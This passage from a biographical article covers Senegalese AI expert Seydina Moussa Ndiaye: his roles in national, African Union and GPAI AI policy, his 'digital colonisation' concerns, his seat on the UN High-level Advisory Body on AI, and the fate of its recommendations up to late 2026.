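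The new government has nevertheless kept the old strategy. Senegal's August 2026 paper to the ITU presents it as current, under a slightly different name but with the same dates, 2023 to 2028, though it may be guiding less of the work than this implies. In *Goin' Digital* (2025), the German development agency GIZ wrote that Senegal's digital transformation was slow, that public institutions lacked some of the necessary skills, and that rural people and women had the most trouble accessing digital services. New projects are still starting, including the Senegal AI Scaling Hub, which the government and the Gates Foundation launched on 29 October 2026 to speed up the use of AI in several important sectors (Xalima, *Intelligence artificielle : le Sénégal veut passer des ambitions aux applications concrètes*, 2026).

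### The Senegalese Association for Artificial Intelligence

Outside government, Ndiaye's main platform in Senegal is the Senegalese Association for Artificial Intelligence (ASIA), which he heads. In about 2023 it had sixty members, some of them living abroad. His biographies do not say when it began or whether he founded it.

ASIA belongs to AI Hub Sénégal, a federation that also includes GalsenAI, a community of AI practitioners, and the Institut des Algorithmes du Sénégal, a research and training centre. The French programme pays the hub's running costs and relies on the hub for many activities, including collecting data for translation between French and Senegalese languages such as Wolof, Pulaar and Serer. Bécue argued that most AI projects in Senegal would benefit, because any service for the general public has to work in the languages people speak. He credited this work to the hub as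 a whole, so ASIA's share is unclear.

ASCII, which represents computer science researchers, is a separate association from ASIA. ASCII helped design the French programme's summer schools for lecturers, the first of which took place in April 2025. In May 2025 it was due to join the hub but had not yet done so.

### The African Union and the GPAI

Ndiaye worked as an expert on two African Union (AU) texts, a white paper on AI and a continental strategy. His biographies do not clearly distinguish the two. eLearning Africa mentions only the strategy, the Centre on Regulation in Europe mentions only the white paper, and Fudan University calls him a "core expert" on both. In his interview with Socialnetlink, Ndiaye treated them as separate documents, attributing the strategy to the AU Commission, the union's executive, and the white paper to NEPAD, its development agency.

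The white paper is mainly about regulation and responsible use. The agency released a draft in February 2024 that recommended standards and certification for AI systems, supervised testing, and national councils to monitor how organisations use AI. Its proposals to governments are not binding.

The African Union's *Stratégie Continentale sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2024) has a wider scope and more political weight. Ministers from the member states endorsed it in Accra in July 2024. It presents AI as a way to reach the goals of Agenda 2063 and calls on governments to build skills and infrastructure, limit risks, attract investment and cooperate. The 2019 adoption date in a Socialnetlink timeline must be a mistake, because Ndiaye said in January 2024, in UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*, that the strategy would appear soon.

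Both are collective texts, and no source identifies a passage that Ndiaye wrote. His work for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that brings experts together on AI policy, is even less documented. Senegal was the first African country to join. Three sources describe Ndiaye as a GPAI expert or contributor, but none names a working group or report.

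In the Socialnetlink interview, given while he was still directing the FORCE-N jobs programme, Ndiaye said that more than twenty African countries had written AI strategies but were slow to carry them out and often had no clear plan for doing so. He said that in several countries, local communities and sometimes companies were ahead of the state. The criticism fits Senegal fairly well, although he did not single it out.

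He also warned African governments against copying strict rules from elsewhere before their legislators understood the technology and the local companies that would have to follow the rules. He still wanted a framework, urgently, to check that AI products built or used in Africa had been properly validated, especially AI agents, which can act on their surroundings with less supervision. He argued that these checks should follow international standards so that African products could also sell abroad. Such a framework is compatible with his warning if its rules concentrate on testing, but he did not say how a small start-up would pay for the tests. He thought that some rules could not work within one country and would have to be continental or even global.

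## The UN advisory body and his work since

### A seat on the advisory body

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI and gave it a year to recommend how countries should govern the technology together. It had no power to make rules. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance* (2023), the body's members were to cover international governance, a shared understanding of the risks, and ways AI could help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on matters such as poverty, health and schooling. Guterres wanted their first proposals by the end of 2023, to inform talks on the Global Digital Compact, a digital policy agreement that governments were due to adopt at a summit in September 2024.

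The United Nations originally planned to appoint up to 32 experts, according to its *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Its final list, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), has 39 names and dates Ndiaye's appointment to 26 October 2023, when he was a lecturer at UN-CHK. UN News and Fudan University both give the number as 38, probably because they don't count Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, who is on the list.

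The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* puts the number of nominations at more than 2,000. Ndiaye has put it at 1,800, including self-nominations. Either way, roughly one nominee in fifty got a seat. It is unknown who nominated Ndiaye.

The members were 20 women and 19 men from 33 countries. Five worked for technology companies (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and Hugging Face). Six came from African countries, and Ndiaye was the only West African. All the members served in a personal capacity, not on behalf of a country or employer, although his hosts at an event in Rome called him the body's "African representative" in Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Global governance for artificial intelligence* (2025).

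### Fears of a new colonisation

On 3 January 2024, about ten weeks after Ndiaye's appointment, the UN republished an interview he had given to UN News. In it, he said AI could help Africa by solving some problems in farming and easing the shortage of health staff. He gave no farming example, but his own thesis had addressed such a problem. He also hoped AI would make African cultures better known and more valued elsewhere, an interest that goes back at least to the online encyclopedia he worked on at Gaston Berger University. He saw growing interest in AI among young people founding companies, and thought international help could speed it up.

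"The biggest threat for me is colonization," he went on. He feared that large multinationals would impose their products across the continent and leave no room for local ones. He argued that most of the data Africans generate belongs to multinationals whose infrastructure is outside Africa, and that most African AI experts also work outside Africa. Local companies therefore lack the data, machines and people they need to compete with the multinationals.

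Ndiaye gave no figures, but the evidence strongly supports him on computing hardware. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN AI Advisory Body's final report, noted that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. His point about data is slightly imprecise, because a company that holds personal data does not necessarily own it legally. But the company usually controls who can train a model on the data, which is enough for his argument. The loss of talent is real but less complete than it sounds, since experts abroad can still help, and his own association, ASIA, has members in the diaspora.

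The word "impose" is harder to defend. Many Africans use foreign AI products because they are cheap or work well, and keeping those products out would hurt these users first. Ndiaye's argument is better understood as a long-term one, that customers benefit now but a local industry may never form. Whether that is harmful overall depends on whether local companies could catch up with more data, computing power and staff. He did not address this in the interview.

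He also feared that companies would use Africa to test technologies they could not easily test elsewhere. He was thinking of AI combined with biotechnology, such as chips implanted in people. He said existing regulations were ineffective and did not account for some of these uses, so trials "could happen without anyone knowing". He cited no case, and the danger he described was hypothetical. It is mainly an argument for better supervision, since a country that cannot enforce its present rules on trials would gain little from new ones about AI.

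Ndiaye wanted foreign companies to involve local people, but he did not ask them to leave. He also wanted scientific cooperation that went beyond the major powers and helped the least developed countries. He expected the advisory body to be a good place to argue for this and said it had "no taboo subjects".

Others in Senegal share his worry. allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026), published on 5 October, quotes Ndiaye Dia, who founded the Institut des Algorithmes du Sénégal and is not the same person as Seydina Moussa Ndiaye. Dia said that Africa takes part in AI as a testing ground, a market and a supplier of data, but is absent from decisions about what the systems are for. Dia's institute and ASIA belong to the same federation, so the two men may agree partly because they belong to a small community whose members know each other's arguments.

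Abdoullah Cissé, a specialist in digital law and former rector of the university in Bambey, takes a more relaxed view. A second allAfrica article titled *Sénégal* (2026), from 16 October, reports his remarks at a panel on generative AI in universities, which were not a reply to Ndiaye. Cissé thought that talk of risks often came from poor knowledge of the tools and made people miss the opportunities. He said universities should encourage the use of AI before trying to regulate it, because experience would show what the law needs to contain. He warned that Africa must not miss out again.

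Ndiaye and Cissé hold similar views on rules, since Ndiaye also opposes copying strict laws too early. They differ more on what happens in the meantime. Cissé expects people to learn by using the tools, while Ndiaye worries that widespread use of foreign tools will make dependence permanent. Cissé's approach suits a classroom, where a teacher can correct a bad policy the next year, much better than a medical trial, where some injuries are permanent. Cissé also said that errors mostly affect free or cheap AI models. If that is right, people who cannot pay for better ones will get the worst results, which supports Ndiaye's case.

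### From the interim report to the Geneva briefing

The advisory body published an interim report in December 2023, less than two months after its launch. The members argued that the world needed common governance of AI and proposed five principles for it. Governance should include everyone and serve the public interest. It should develop alongside rules on data and shared pools of data. It should be universal, involve companies, researchers and civil society as well as states, and rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals. The interim report did not settle which institutions would carry out this governance.

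The members then met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore. They held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions, and asked about 350 experts how they saw the risks. ITU's *AI Governance Day* dates the last meeting, in Singapore, to 28 and 29 May 2024.

On 27 August 2024, three weeks before the final report came out, Ndiaye briefed journalists in Geneva with Carme Artigas, the body's co-chair and a former Spanish secretary of state. The United Nations' *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024) includes a rough machine transcript of the briefing. Ndiaye introduced the members and their consultations, and Artigas explained the reasons for a global approach. Most of his other remarks were short answers to questions.

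An Associated Press reporter asked about workers who feared losing their jobs. Ndiaye said that AI would eliminate some jobs, as earlier technologies had, but would also create many. He thought it would mostly change how people work and was more an opportunity than a threat. He offered no evidence for this. Artigas referred the question to the specialised agencies.

Another journalist asked whether the recommendations would be binding. Ndiaye replied that each state would decide what to do with them. He asked all states to support them because they would give the Global South, broadly the world's developing countries, a place to speak. Artigas added that the group only advised Guterres, who could choose whether to put formal proposals to governments.

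A third journalist suggested that technology companies had too much influence on the body. Ndiaye disagreed. He said that if everyone was to take part, that had to include the companies, and he saw "no problem with having them inside". Eight months earlier he had called multinationals the biggest threat to Africa, but his objection was to companies acting without local people. A committee where an executive from Google sits with a lecturer from Dakar is close to what he had asked for. Membership did not necessarily give them equal influence, since the companies could draw on far more staff and information than he could.

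When a reporter asked Ndiaye whether it was too early to make rules for such a fast-changing technology, he agreed that nobody knew its future but saw this as a reason to start discussing it together.

### *Governing AI for Humanity*

The body released its final report on 19 September 2024. Global Partners Digital, which had supported the members during the process, notes in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that the principles were the same as in the interim report. The final version added a set of institutions.

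| Recommendation | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts would report every year on what AI can do, its risks and what remains uncertain. |
| Policy dialogue | Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year to compare approaches and share serious incidents voluntarily. |
| Standards exchange | Standards bodies and other experts would keep a common register of definitions and standards and look for gaps. |
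| Capacity development network | Centres in different countries would share training, computing power and data with officials, researchers and entrepreneurs. |
| Global fund | Public and private donors would help countries that cannot otherwise get computing power, data or testing tools. |
| Data framework | Countries would agree on common principles for training data, including its origin, use and exchange. |
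| AI office | A small team in the UN Secretariat would support the other six projects and advise the Secretary-General. |

The members considered an international agency for AI but did not recommend one for the time being. To argue for more inclusive institutions, they counted which countries belonged to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. About 68 other UN member states had joined some but not all. Ndiaye obscured this in his 2025 speech in Rome when he said that existing initiatives involved "only seven countries on a continuous basis". The count leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, so the 118 countries were not absent from every international discussion of AI.

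Three recommendations relate directly to what Ndiaye said in January 2024. The capacity network would give researchers in poorer countries access to computers and data. It might also slow the loss of talent by giving people a reason to stay, although one of its proposed fellowships would send promising people to universities or technology companies, and some might not come back. The fund would help pay for all this. The members spoke only of the fund putting "a floor under the AI divide", since even rich countries struggle to get enough computing power.

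Of the seven recommendations, the data framework comes closest to addressing his complaint about foreign companies. Its aims include fair compensation for the people whose data trains AI systems. But the members said it would create no new rights over data, so a multinational that now controls data from Senegal would keep that control unless another law prevented it. None of the recommendations deals specifically with his fear of secret trials on humans.

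These similarities do not show that Ndiaye wrote any of the recommendations. The text represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. Concern about poorer countries was also common in the group, and Guterres had raised it at the launch.

Ndiaye became one of the report's advocates. At RomeCup 2025, an event for young people interested in technology, he called for a "new social contract" to distribute the benefits of AI fairly and singled out the scientific panel, the policy dialogue and the fund. He told the Africa Soft Power Summit the same year that Africa should help write the rules, not just receive them. Africa Soft Power's *AI, Inclusion, and Africa’s Voice in the Digital Future* (2025) quotes his demand for governance that is "co-designed - not imposed". These talks repeat his 2024 position and add little detail on how African governments should use any seats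 they gain.

### What became of the recommendations

Governments took up the scientific panel first. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that they promised one in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 and that the General Assembly created it in August 2025. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed its 40 members for three years. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records a vote of 117 to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against. The American delegate called the panel and the policy dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The United States has the most powerful AI companies, so its opposition could limit what the panel learns from them.

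Ndiaye is not on the panel. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one Senegalese scientist, Adji Bousso Dieng, who works at Princeton University. She is an example of the emigration he described, but her membership also shows that an expert abroad can still give Senegal a place in such a group.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, a much wider membership than the seven initiatives had. The co-chairs' summary calls for developing countries to be able to build and govern AI, not only use it, which is very close to Ndiaye's position. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, so the meetings are less frequent than the two a year that the advisory body wanted.

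The fund has made less progress. In February 2026 Guterres asked for 3 billion dollars, in remarks published by the United Nations. An equal split would give each of the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives about 25 million dollars, not much more than the 15 million euros of financing for Senegal's TAOUEY supercomputer. *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, an undated article in The Eastleigh Voice, reports that he was still preparing recommendations for it. There is no sign yet that donors have paid in.

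Ndiaye has been most active in the capacity network. He spoke about it at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists him as the representative from Senegal. The network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue, and he later said "we launched it". HIIG, a Berlin research institute and the network's first German member, describes it as a group of universities, research centres and civil-society organisations from more than 20 countries (HIIG, 2026).

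Accounts of the network's origin differ. Zong (2026), in *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building*, writes that a centre at Fudan University developed it with partners from Senegal, India and other countries. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that two Saudi institutions and Kenya started it and others joined later. Each version favours the country it comes from. Neither names Ndiaye's research group as the Senegalese partner, though his role makes it a plausible candidate. It is too early to know how much computing power or training the network will provide.

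### Shanghai and the Fudan profile

Later that month Ndiaye joined a round table that Fudan University and its centre for AI governance organised at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A profile of him appeared on the Fudan website on 16 July, the day before the conference opened. Fudan lists no post for him, and the profile is almost certainly a speaker biography.

In an interview with the Chinese state news site 中国网 (*塞内加尔人工智能专家:中国开放态度为全球南方AI发展带来机遇*, 2026), he praised China's openness and called cooperation with it a great opportunity for Africa. He also welcomed the Global Dialogue as the best way to bring countries to the same table, and thought that the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted, could help as well.

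His hosts chose which remarks to publish, and a guest is likely to be polite. His 2024 argument about multinationals also applies to China, because African countries could come to depend on Chinese models and data centres in the same way. Chinese help would address his concern if it left Africans with skills, machines and control of their data. A second supplier would also give African governments more bargaining power. In the published remarks, he did not say what conditions he would attach to Chinese help.

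### Positions in late 2026

The Fudan profile of July 2026, the latest dated list of Ndiaye's positions, lists him as director of the ALIVE research group at UN-CHK, president of ASIA and an expert for the GPAI. His work on the UN advisory body ended with its one-year term in 2024. eLearning Africa's website for its June 2026 conference still lists him under FORCE-N, but only beside the biography from about 2023.

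ALIVE stands for AI Living Lab for Innovative and Viable Ethical Policies and Systems. A living lab tries out ideas with the people who will use them. According to IDRC's *AI Living Lab for Innovative and Viable Ethical Policies and Systems*, the Dakar group is building a shared platform with AI algorithms and a large database, studying responsible AI across several disciplines, and explaining AI to young people, officials and businesses. The platform could help with the shortage of local data and tools that worried Ndiaye in 2024, if outside researchers and start-ups can use it.

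IDRC, Canada's public funder of research in developing countries, supports the project through a programme it runs with the British foreign ministry. The grant is 548,900 Canadian dollars over 24 months. That is about 23,000 dollars a month for all three tasks, enough to pay for a small team but not for much computing power. IDRC lists the project as active but gives no start date and no publications, so there is little basis yet for judging the group's research.
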